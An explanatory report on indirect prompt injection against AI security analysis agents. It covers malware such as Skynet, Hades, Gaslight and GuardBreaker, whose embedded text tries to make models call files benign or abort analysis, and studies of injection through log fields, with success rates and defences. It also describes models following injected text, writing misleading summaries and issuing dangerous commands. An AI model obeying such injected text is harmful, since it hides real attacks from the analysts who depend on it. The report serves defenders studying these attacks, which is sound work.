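# Prompt injection against AI security analysis tools, and the combination of signatures with language models

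## How security tools use language models, and why attackers can write to them

Security teams now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read suspicious files, source code, logs and alerts and report what they find. Attackers write much of that material, so they can add words to a program or a web request that do nothing to the computer and are meant only for a model. They hope the model will label an attack harmless, describe it wrongly or stop working on it. Manipulating a model through the material it reads, rather than through its user's request, is called indirect prompt injection. The words the attacker adds are called injected text. The target is an analysis agent, a language model that reads security evidence and returns a verdict, a summary or a recommendation, with or without the use of other software.

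Defenders also have a much older tool, the signature, which is a fixed description of known or suspicious content that a machine can check. Signature matching does not interpret the meaning of text, so persuasion has no effect on it, though attackers can evade it in other ways. Many products now combine signatures with language models.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew 444 responses from security staff, found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The 79% includes machine learning of every kind, so the share that uses language models may well be lower.

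### One file's path through a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines it as the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* divides the work into five jobs: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter, and responding to the threats that turn out to be real. Triage is the first sorting of files or alerts by urgency.

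Security tools sort events because there are too many for people to read. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the US standards agency's guide (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, including a login attempt or a software update. Very few events are incidents, which actually or imminently endanger a system or its data. The guide recommends that organisations rely on technical filters to reduce the events to a number people can read.

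Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*, follow one file through most of the triage and analysis process. Routine monitoring of employees' computers finds a script whose code is deliberately hard to read. The analyst looks up the file's fingerprint in Google's database, which already contains the file. If the file were unknown, the analyst would upload a copy, and the service would run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. A triage agent gathers the existing intelligence and identifies the script as SELFDRIVE, a backdoor that gives an outsider access to the machine. An analysis agent then decodes the script, extracts the address of the server it reports to, and finds that the script can download more code and run it in memory.

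The analyst then takes over. A search of the company's logs shows no successful contact with that address, and the analyst disconnects the infected computer from the network and blocks both the address and the fake download site that delivered the script. Passing a case on like this, to deeper analysis or to a human, is called escalation. The example comes from the product's maker and everything in it goes well, but it still fairly illustrates the order of work and how much the analyst relies on the agents' account of the file.

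### What a signature checks and what a model adds

The fingerprint in that example is a hash, the simplest kind of signature. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one byte produces a different one.

A YARA rule looks for patterns inside the file instead. *Getting started*, a guide to the newest version of YARA from VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, describes a rule as a set of text or byte patterns plus a true-or-false condition. Its sample rule lists two byte sequences and a scrambled alphabet, and matches any file that contains at least one of the three. Sigma is the common format for log rules, and its maintainers, SigmaHQ, publish more than 3,000 of them. A log rule might match every event in which someone adds an account to a machine's administrators.

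A rule hit occurs when a signature matches a file or event. A hit can determine the verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious), but often it is only a reason to investigate further. SigmaHQ keeps a separate class of broad rules that serve only as starting points for analysts. Google Threat Intelligence's *Threat Profiles GA, Agentic Public Preview, Crowdsourced AI and new sandbox capabilities* (2025) introduces similar YARA rules, whose hits need further checking before a file can be called malicious.

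A language model helps with that further checking because it can explain code that matches no known pattern. VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) describes an SVG file that no antivirus engine on the service had flagged. SVG is a text-based image format that can carry scripts. The output of the service's model described an image that displayed a fake Colombian courts page with a progress bar while a hidden script unpacked a malicious archive and forced its download. Staff opened the file in a controlled environment and saw the fake page appear as described.

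A model can also weigh context. Three of 63 engines had flagged an old Flash file, and the model identified it as a game with 3D graphics and a level editor. The file's scrambled code and encryption are common in malware, but games also use them to prevent copying. VirusTotal picked both cases to present a new feature, so they show what a model can add but not how often it is wrong.

The third contribution of language models is that they can summarise hundreds of log lines in a paragraph. Analysts in one organisation asked for more modest help. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, reports on a ten-month deployment in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. According to the survey, 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or generating commands, and 22% were about writing and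 editing text.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC staff, found that most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries that models wrote without human help often left out critical details or got facts wrong, even though no attacker was trying to cause errors.

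### The main kinds of analysis agent

File-explanation tools take a file and return a description. The best-known is VirusTotal's Code Insight, the model in the two cases above. At its launch in 2023, according to TechSpot's *VirusTotal can now scan and analyze potentially malicious scripts using AI*, it handled only some PowerShell files (Windows scripts) and had no access to antivirus results or other data about the file, so its only information about a script was what the script's author had written. Google has since extended it to Flash and SVG files and, experimentally, to Windows, Linux and macOS programs. Google's newer conversational agents analyze more kinds of data, including Windows event logs, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Release Notes* for November 2026.

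Alert assistants work on the SOC's queue. The main example is Microsoft Security Copilot, which includes a Security Alert Triage Agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears, examines the evidence and reaches a verdict. If it classifies the alert as a false alarm, it resolves it. If it classifies the threat as real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The agent first handled phishing emails reported by employees, and Microsoft extended it to identity and cloud alerts in 2026. Letting it resolve alerts comes close to handing over the core decision that most of the interviewed practitioners wanted to keep, although the agent records its reasoning and analysts can change the classification afterwards.

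The third kind connects a model to reverse-engineering software, which turns a compiled program back into something a person can read. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, linked models to one such program, IDA Pro, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. The same approach works with Ghidra, a free alternative. The model can request a function's code, rename the function, add comments and move on to the next. Some set-ups also let the model run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), an article on a malware sample that contained text aimed at such models.

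### How indirect prompt injection works

All three kinds of agent assemble their input in much the same way, and the attack depends on that assembly.

1. The attacker puts text into something the defender will collect. In a program this can be a comment or a string, a piece of text stored in the code. In a web request it can be the requested address or the field in which a browser identifies itself.
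2. The tool extracts text from the evidence. An SVG file is text already. A compiled program first goes through a decompiler, which reconstructs readable code and keeps the strings.
3. The tool builds a prompt. In the Talos set-up, a single prompt holds the descriptions of the available tools, some general instructions and the analyst's request, and in later rounds also the output of earlier commands, such as a list of strings or a whole decompiled function.
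4. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and generates its answer from the whole.

Nothing in the fourth step reliably separates the analyst's words from the attacker's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to instructions, or by marking off the untrusted part of a prompt. David C argues that such measures try to add a distinction that the underlying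 technology lacks, and that the problem may never have a complete fix.

Injected text does not have to be a command. Talos left out of its prompts the fact that the file was malicious, because when the analyst's prompt said so, the model assumed that every function was malicious, which biased its analysis. Talos did not test a false statement from the malware's author, but an attacker has an obvious reason to try one. A filter that looks for commands would miss a false cover story, which is text that offers an innocent explanation for suspicious evidence without giving an order.

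### Why security evidence is a hard case

David C's example is a recruitment tool that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A recruiter can assume that most applicants are honest, but SOC analysts cannot assume the same of the files and requests they receive, because a person or tool has already flagged them as suspicious.

Delivery is also easier than in the usual web scenario, where, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attacker has to place text on a page that the victim will later retrieve. A server routinely logs an attacker's request, so the attack and the text meant to excuse it can arrive together. The attacker doesn't need a password or existing access to the network. Pandey and Bhujang list web addresses, browser identifiers, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames among the fields an outsider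 can fill in. Once a tool copies a log entry into a prompt, an attempted username and a server-generated timestamp are both just text. The prompt loses provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and who controlled its contents, unless the tool deliberately includes it.

A tool that skips the parts of a file where an attacker can write freely may lose useful evidence. Comments have no effect when a program runs, but stripping them out before analysis would have removed the best lead in the Colombian campaign. The attackers changed most of the code from one file to the next but left the same Spanish comments in all of them. VirusTotal wrote a very basic YARA rule around those comments, ran it over the past year's files and got 523 matches.

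### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most direct aim is to make the agent label a malicious file or event benign. The effect depends on how the label is used. If an analyst treats it as one opinion among several, the effect may be small. In Microsoft's triage agent, however, a verdict of "false alarm" resolves the alert, and the incident does not stay open for anyone to investigate.

An attacker may settle for a misleading summary that omits the attack or plays it down, even if it contains no false label. Pandey and Bhujang treat this as a separate goal from a wrong label or a recommendation to do nothing, and note that any of the three can delay containment or mislead the analyst. A misleading summary is also hard to attribute to an attacker, because models often omit important details without being manipulated.

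The agent may also abandon the analysis, stopping or refusing before it reaches a conclusion. Talos saw this happen by accident. Its small local model kept losing track of its instructions and quitting after about a dozen functions, probably because the prompt had grown too long and the software had cut part of it off. Whether a missing answer helps an attacker depends on what the system does with unfinished cases. Sending them to a person takes extra time, while letting them through has the same effect as a verdict of benign.

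When an agent has tools, a fourth possibility is that it takes an unsafe action. Pandey and Bhujang exclude this from their study by assuming a model that can only write. For models that can act, David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. That worst case differs greatly between products. For cloud and identity alerts, the permissions Microsoft lists for its triage agent let it read security data and manage alerts, so a hijacked agent could close a real alert but could not use those permissions to run programs. Security Copilot's guided response offers what Microsoft describes as one-click actions for containing and repairing an incident. A person has to make the click, but may be relying on the model's summary. A reverse-engineering assistant with shell access has no such limit unless its owner builds one, and Talos warns that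 injection and tool abuse could expose confidential code or run commands on the researcher's own machine.

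## Injected text found in real malware

Malware authors have been putting text addressed to language models in their files since at least January 2025. At first they mostly tried to make the model call the file harmless. In 2026 several groups instead tried to make the model stop before it reached a verdict. The purpose of these texts is rarely in doubt, since they do nothing when the program runs, but there is much less evidence that they work.

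### Requests for a benign verdict

The earliest example in Talos's collection is FRUITSHELL, which Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes as a simple reverse shell. A reverse shell makes an infected computer connect to the attacker, who can then run commands on it. The malware's author wrote it in PowerShell and disguised the connection code with variables named after fruit. In a two-line comment at the top, the author tells language models that the file needs no analysis and that the script only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code to do so.

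The remark about prime numbers is a cover story. Fetterman notes that Google's threat analysts reported FRUITSHELL in active use, but this isn't evidence that the comment has ever fooled a model, because the shell works either way.

The first public report of such a text concerned a different file, a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and Check Point Research published an analysis on 25 June. The author put the injected text in the compiled program as a string, ordering the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and answer with a fixed phrase reporting that it found no malware.

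Check Point tried the file on two OpenAI models. The researchers first made sure that the model could do no damage if the attack worked, then had o3 examine the code. It continued its analysis and did not produce the phrase, and GPT-4.1 gave a similar result. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter article on the same sample, the model correctly flagged the file as malicious and added that the program attempts a prompt injection. The test covered only one text and two models that are now old, and Check Point thought the text was probably never close to working.

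The rest of Skynet looks unfinished too. It checks for signs that it is running in a virtual machine, tries to read the user's private key for remote logins, and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it prints the stolen data to its own output instead of sending it anywhere, and it prepares resources that it never uses. Check Point was tempted to call it a component or a proof of concept, and could only guess why its author had added the injected text. A consultant at the company told The Stack that the malware was definitely not up to the standard expected of a state.

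### Texts meant to stop the analysis

In June 2026, injected text appeared in a live attack on software developers. Researchers call this wave Hades and consider it part of a longer campaign known as Shai-Hulud and Miasma. The attackers published malicious versions of existing packages on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download code. The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages in one wave. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that on 8 June the attackers published malicious versions of six more packages in under a minute.

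Each poisoned package in the first wave contained a small file that Python runs automatically at start-up. That file downloads Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and uses it to run a scrambled script. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists passwords for cloud services and keys for remote logins among the things the script steals. Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages, found that the attackers kept changing how they delivered the malware. Some later packages used compiled extensions to start it.

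The injected text is a large comment at the start of the JavaScript file, according to a description that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. The comment combines fake system instructions, which imitate the directions a model receives from its operator, with text about nuclear and biological weapons that is likely to trigger a model's safety rules. The malicious code begins after the comment. The analysts Schneier quotes thought the attackers were targeting scanners that send the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. They wrote that the model in a weak scanner might refuse, become confused or classify the file before reaching the malware.

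Hades also contained a plain request for a benign verdict. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, found text telling the model to ignore the code below it. According to a summary of that finding by ESET, a Slovak security company, the model was then supposed to report the package as clean.

Endor Labs quarantined all six packages of 8 June within 30 minutes of publication, despite the injected text. One warning sign was that the attackers had used Bun to upload Python packages, for which programmers normally use Python's own tools. A comment inside a package does not change the record of how it was uploaded. The quick response does not show how a scanner that relied on a model alone would have performed.

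Later the same month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate text, found in a backdoor for Apple computers. Someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May, and the researchers noticed it in early June when Apple added a rule for it to XProtect, the malware scanner built into its computers. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Part of the evidence is the name of Apple's rule, which belongs to a group of signatures that the company associates with North Korean malware.

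Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes of text. The author imitated the markers that analysis tools often use to separate a file's contents from the rest of the prompt, so a model might mistake the text that follows for messages from the software running it. The messages report an expired token, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and include false warnings about security flaws, but none of them asks for a verdict of benign. They make the model's session appear to be breaking down, and SentinelLABS concludes that the aim was to make the model abort, cut short or refuse the analysis.

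Earlier malware used simpler methods. SentinelLABS mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code with a fixed string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the code. SentinelLABS contrasts this string, and the single blocks of text in Skynet and Hades, with the series of messages in Gaslight.

Unlike Skynet, Gaslight is capable malware. It gives its operator an interactive shell and can collect browser data and a copy of the computer's password store. It also removes the access token for its control channel from its error messages, so that investigators cannot recover the token from logs. SentinelLABS analyzed the file without running it and does not report testing the 38 messages against a model.

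On 23 June, a month after the upload, the conventional engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the file. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later counted 29 vendors that detected a Gaslight sample. The SentinelLABS report does not connect the missed detections to the injected text. The engines that missed the file were static ones, which compare a file's contents with known patterns, whereas the injected messages imitate a language model's prompt. Apple's rule recognised the file by its hash, so the messages did not affect that detection either.

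The next case, GuardBreaker, involved UAC-0099, a group that researchers associate with Russia. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 31 August that ESET had found the injected text in a script the group used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 uses and that brings further malware onto the machine. The Ukrainian government's computer emergency team had already described the infection chain that includes MATCHBOIL in July. According to Markovic, UAC-0099 passes confirmed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

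The attackers wrote a comment in this script asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted to trigger an AI scanner's safety rules so that the scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code. The company takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target to use such a scanner. The group's malware had already checked for defenders' tools in other recent attacks, where it looked for running copies of IDA and Wireshark, two programs that analysts use. ESET calls GuardBreaker a very simple attempt at prompt injection and does not report that it stopped any scanner.

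### Why a refusal can help the attacker

How much a refusal helps the attacker depends, as with any unfinished analysis, on how the surrounding software handles it. Suppose a company scans every new package before its developers can install it, and the scanner blocks a package if a model classifies the file as malicious. If the model refuses to discuss the text about weapons, its output contains no verdict. Unless the programmers planned for this, the scanner may let the package through like any other that the model did not flag, and the attack would succeed without the model ever classifying the code as safe.

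Better resistance to commands would not necessarily solve this. The two models in Check Point's test treated Skynet's orders as part of the file and ignored them. But a model that stops at a request for nuclear weapons is applying its developer's safety rule to a comment that nobody seriously meant as a request. In principle, it could ignore every command in a file and still refuse because of the subject. ESET's account contains no test of whether the models in today's scanners refuse when they meet a comment like GuardBreaker's. A model may well treat the comment as part of somebody else's script and carry on.

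An attacker can also try to prevent a verdict by making a file very long. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. This was apparently meant to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Talos's small local model probably ran into much the same limit by accident.

Zscaler, a cloud security company, recommends that a scanner escalate, and never clear, any file it refuses to analyse, even when a safety rule caused the refusal. ESET also recommends further checks when output is missing, and advises companies to find out what their tools do after a refusal or an unfinished task. Escalation removes the attacker's main benefit, but ESET warns that attackers could deliberately steer agents towards steps that need human review and exploit the delay. However, a request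 for a nuclear weapon in the middle of a download script will probably make an analyst who opens the file more suspicious than an ordinary script would.

### How widely the technique has spread

The cases so far became public because researchers looked closely at particular files. Talos has also searched for such files systematically. In September 2026 it released CAIRN, a research toolkit. Fetterman (2026) describes it in *Introducing CAIRN* as a way to find malware with traces of AI without downloading or running the files. CAIRN searches existing records about each file, such as extracted text strings, sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels.

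Talos's CAIRN toolkit uses up to 24 filters, each for a different kind of trace. One looks for the internet addresses of AI companies' services, and another for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit then applies YARA rules in three tiers. The first checks whether a file contains any traces of AI, the second looks for combinations that suggest an operational purpose, and the third matches the file to a known malware family.

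Many of the files that such a search finds have nothing to do with misleading analysts. Some malware uses AI for other purposes. PROMPTFLUX, for example, requests code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid detection, according to PolySwarm's summary of Google's research. Talos classifies malware that tries to influence automated analysis separately, and Fetterman's October 2026 survey covers only that class. Talos collected the survey's 84 distinct samples from January 2025 to July 2026 and sorted them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

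The 84 samples are files, so their number doesn't measure how many attacks or victims there were. One author can produce many slightly different copies of a program, and a single copy can infect many computers. The count may also leave out some texts of the kind that interest Talos, because the filter, as Fetterman describes it, looks for text addressed to AI systems, and GuardBreaker's comment reads more like something a user would type into a chatbot. Adding the 84 to the cases that other companies have published could count some malware twice, because security companies often give the same malware different names.

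The history of one comment is better evidence of spread. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts, which it attributes to at least four distinct actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL, so their authors must have copied only the comment. Not all of them were beginners, since Fetterman mentions an advanced collection of scripts, ROZESHELL, that includes the comment.

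Check Point's 2025 article described malware writing as a conservative craft in which many tricks appear once and then disappear. FRUITSHELL's comment survived, but that is weak evidence that it works, because anyone can paste two lines into a script in seconds and may never learn whether a model read them.

### What Talos's test adds

Talos also tested how models respond, and the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Fetterman considers the technique easy to add but inconsistent in its effect. The result is much more worrying than Check Point's two failed attempts with Skynet.

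The figure applies to the best techniques, so it is not an estimate for an average sample among the 84. It is also a share of runs, and a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A text with a 35% rate might work some of the time on every file, or nearly always on some files and never on others. Running the analysis again would help a defender in the first case but do little in the second.

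Readers cannot tell from the headline number alone which models were tested or how many runs there were. The number also does not distinguish false verdicts of benign from unfinished analyses, which a well-designed scanner can catch much more easily. It is also hard to compare with laboratory results, which often give an attack success rate, usually the share of items that the model judged correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. That measure leaves out files that the model would have misjudged anyway. A simple share of runs may include them, and their number depends on how well the same models handle the same files without the injected text.

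Even so, a 35% success rate would be enough to attract attackers if adding the text carried no risk. The model's output about Skynet suggests that there may be a risk, and Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such text because it has to be readable. A model that the best texts can steer in a third of runs should not be a company's only defense against malicious files.

### Attempts and confirmed successes

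Check Point, SentinelLABS and ESET report no case in which the injected text in Skynet, Gaslight or GuardBreaker caused a security product in actual use to clear or abandon a malicious file. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) states that Gaslight manipulates triage agents, causes them to misread or abort the analysis, and so enables data theft. SentinelLABS had described that only as the malware author's aim. The OECD text is an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and the OECD notes that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. Gaslight can steal data from a computer whether or not a model reads the 38 messages.

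Mascellino's (2026) news report, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, describes the messages more carefully, as designed to derail AI-assisted triage by getting an agent to stop. Readers who see only the headline could still think the backdoor had successfully evaded AI triage.

Some claims of success come from outside the malware cases. The security vendor xorlab writes that early samples achieved no meaningful evasion, but that other projects have fooled specific AI analysis systems. It names one of them, Whisper, and adds that no single text has emerged that works on every model. Researchers have also measured the effect of such texts directly. For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), for example, the company's staff put misleading comments into scripts they already knew to be malicious. Such experiments can show that a model is vulnerable, but not that an attacker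 has got past a product with its other defences in place.

The lack of a confirmed bypass is only mildly reassuring, because the public record is biased towards failed attacks. Researchers can describe a malicious file only after someone has noticed it. If injected text did cause a product to clear a file, the customer might not find out for months, and might then assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. To establish the cause, someone would have to run the same product on the file with and without the text, preferably many times, which few victims are able to do.

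It is somewhat clearer who writes this malware. The technique has moved beyond experiments like Skynet to groups that researchers link to North Korea and Russia, and to the group behind Hades, which OSV calls TeamPCP. It is much harder to say how many organisations have received files with injected text. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tried to answer a similar question for AI-related malware in general by comparing a broad collection of samples with records from customers' computers and networks. The collection included cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. The same comparison for files with injected text would show which have reached real targets and which exist only in researchers' collections.

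## Injection through logs and alerts

An attacker can get text to an analysis agent without malware by sending a web request or failing a login, because servers routinely record the requested address, the browser identifier and the attempted username. The attacker chooses what these fields contain, but investigators need them because the attack itself often appears there.

The text stays in the log and has no effect until an analyst's question brings the entry into a model's prompt. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore call this passive prompt injection in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Some newer systems use ordinary software to gather the evidence and leave only the interpretation to models. Cloudflare (2026) describes one whose agents analyse alerts and pass recommendations to human analysts. Ordinary software can ensure that the model gets the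 entry the server recorded, but an accurate copy still includes whatever the visitor wrote.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how a consultant at the security company tried injecting instructions through three kinds of log (a SIEM is the software in which a SOC collects and searches its logs). He put an instruction in the browser identifier of a web request and asked a model to summarise the log entry, and the summary gave a false source address for the request. Injection also worked through the requested web address and, with another model, through the username of a failed remote login. In the third test, on a failed Windows login, the summary named a payroll computer as the source. An attacker could use a false source to keep analysts busy while the real attack continues elsewhere.

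The Windows log also recorded usernames several times longer than the documented limit, which leaves more room for injected text. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a follow-up from January 2026, Microsoft decided this did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The consultant does not name the models and shows one response for each injection, so his tests show that the attack can work, but not how often.

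### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang measured how often injection through logs works on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then. They generated 200 log entries for each condition. Of these, 80 were harmless and 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to run commands through a web request or to log in with stolen passwords. They injected text into one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged.

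The injected text came in four classes:

- plain commands to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, in which someone senior in security has supposedly approved the entry
- imitations of the log's own structure or of an analyst's notes
- commands that looked encoded, although the words were still readable

The model had three tasks: to label each entry, to summarise it, or to recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested every class on every task with no defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 48 conditions. The first defence, structured prompts, marks off each field and labels its contents as untrusted data. The second adds a keyword filter to structured prompts, removing likely injection phrases before the model reads the entry. The third, constrained output, adds no filter to structured prompts but restricts the answer to a fixed form, such as one of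 three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

The study measured the suppression rate, which is the share of malicious entries that the model labels benign, and the injection success rate, which depends on the task. For labelling, the two rates are the same. For recommendations, the injection success rate is the share of malicious entries for which the model advises no action or discourages escalation. For summaries, the attacker succeeds if the summary follows the injected instruction, omits the attack, or ends with a benign judgement that the log contradicts. Unlike the usual attack success rate, both measures are calculated over all malicious entries.

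The table gives the injection success rate in percent.

| Injected text and task | No defence | Structured prompt | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command, label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False authority, label | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Imitated structure, label | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| False authority, summary | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
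| False authority, recommendation | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Imitated structure, recommendation | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of all classes and tasks | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Plain commands never changed a label, although they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Commands that looked encoded failed in all 12 of their conditions. These failures serve as a partial control, because all 48 conditions include injected text. If the model had often missed these attacks on its own, some entries with encoded-looking commands would also have counted as successes. None did, so the high rates in the table are very probably due to the wording of the injected text.

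The average makes the defences look better than they are because it gives text that never works, which an attacker has no reason to use, the same weight as text that nearly always works. Constrained output had the lowest average attack success rate, but the most effective class of injected text for each task still succeeded against it on 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. The averages also hide large differences between the keyword filter and constrained output. In summaries, the filter did better against imitated structure, and constrained output did better against false authority. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

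### Why summaries are more exposed than labels

To label an entry, the model picks one of a few words, and an obvious attack in the entry is a strong reason to pick "malicious". A summary requires more decisions, such as which facts to include and how much doubt to express, and injected text can influence any of them. In one of the paper's examples, the model described a web request containing an obvious attack on a database as "routine application traffic".

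When the injected text imitated the log's structure and there was no defence, the injection success rate for summaries was 96% but the suppression rate was zero. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly labelling it benign. A company that monitors its agent by counting malicious entries labelled benign would have seen nothing wrong. The agent is meant to save the company from reading the logs, but the company would have to compare them with the summaries to find the damage.

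The suppression rate of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with the model's output in the database example, which also said that the entry "has been classified as benign". Perhaps the scoring only counted labels in a particular form, a weakness that a real monitor could easily share.

### Why constrained output did worse against false authority

Constrained output limits a model to a few permitted answers, so an attacker can't make it write arbitrary text. But false authority changed 33% of labels under constrained output (about 40 of 120 entries), compared with 15% (18 entries) with structured prompts alone. The difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

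Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, so it limits the form of the answer but does not stop the claim from affecting the judgement behind it. They suggest that when the model has few answers to choose from, its deference to the supposed official leads it to answer "benign" more often.

The timing explains why constrained output does not solve the problem, but not why it did worse, since structured prompts also leave the false claim in place. The extra errors must come from the restriction itself. A model that can write freely might give a hedged answer, which doesn't count as benign, and the restriction may turn some of those hedges into benign labels. Pandey and Bhujang did not test this. They also describe the choice as binary, although their method includes a third label, "suspicious", that a model in doubt could have used.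 The restriction may have had the same effect on recommendations, where the rate rose from 11% to 20%. It helped with summaries, where the rate fell from 44% to 24%.

### How far the results reach

Pandey and Bhujang give a good reason not to apply old results to new models. They built a simple simulator that predicted a model's behaviour from earlier research on prompt injection, then compared its predictions with how GPT-4o-mini actually behaved. The simulator predicted that plain commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries when there was no defence, but they suppressed none. Across the conditions, its predictions correlated only loosely with the results, at 0.22 to 0.47 depending on the task. Their own percentages will probably be just as unreliable for later models, and they call the study a snapshot of one model.

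The finding that plausible claims work better than plain commands has more support. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. An outsider sent requests that caused errors and put a false explanation of the fault, with a matching repair, into the error logs. The repair would weaken the system, for example by installing an old version of a program with a known security flaw. The injected text resembles a false cover story but also recommends an action.

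In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agent proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. In some of the successful attacks, the agent added true details about the system to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer than the attacker's original text. The researchers then replaced the false explanation with ten standard injection commands, in the set-up where their own attack had worked best. None of the commands succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the runs.

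Another weakness of Pandey and Bhujang's study is that its logs were synthetic. The researchers took the fields and attack types from two public network datasets but filled in the contents from templates. Real logging software may cut off or re-encode what a visitor sends. Pasquini and colleagues saw the effect of re-encoding in a hotel booking system, one of their three test applications. An outsider could get text into its records only through URLs, and URL encoding garbled the words. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% on a social network that recorded more of what users typed.

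Karanjai and colleagues tested three models in commercial use on a much larger set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained injected text. They report an average attack success rate of 83.4% under baseline conditions. This figure is not comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% because the attacker's goals included creating false alarms and extracting information as well as hiding activity. Injected text spread over several log entries, which a filter that checks one entry at a time can miss, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining defences reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

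Pandey and Bhujang's model could only write text, but in *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands on cloud systems and asked them to investigate problems recorded in logs. He intercepted the commands so that none of them ran. He mainly measured the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word. When the operator told the models they could fix issues, this share ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. When the operator told them only to report issues, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's was below 2%.

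A log can still influence a model that scores zero on that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials with injected text, but none on the harmless logs that Shah used for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the trials with injected text and 18% of those with harmless logs, and Llama did so on 44% of the harmless logs. Some of these models would therefore be unsafe with such tools even without an attacker.

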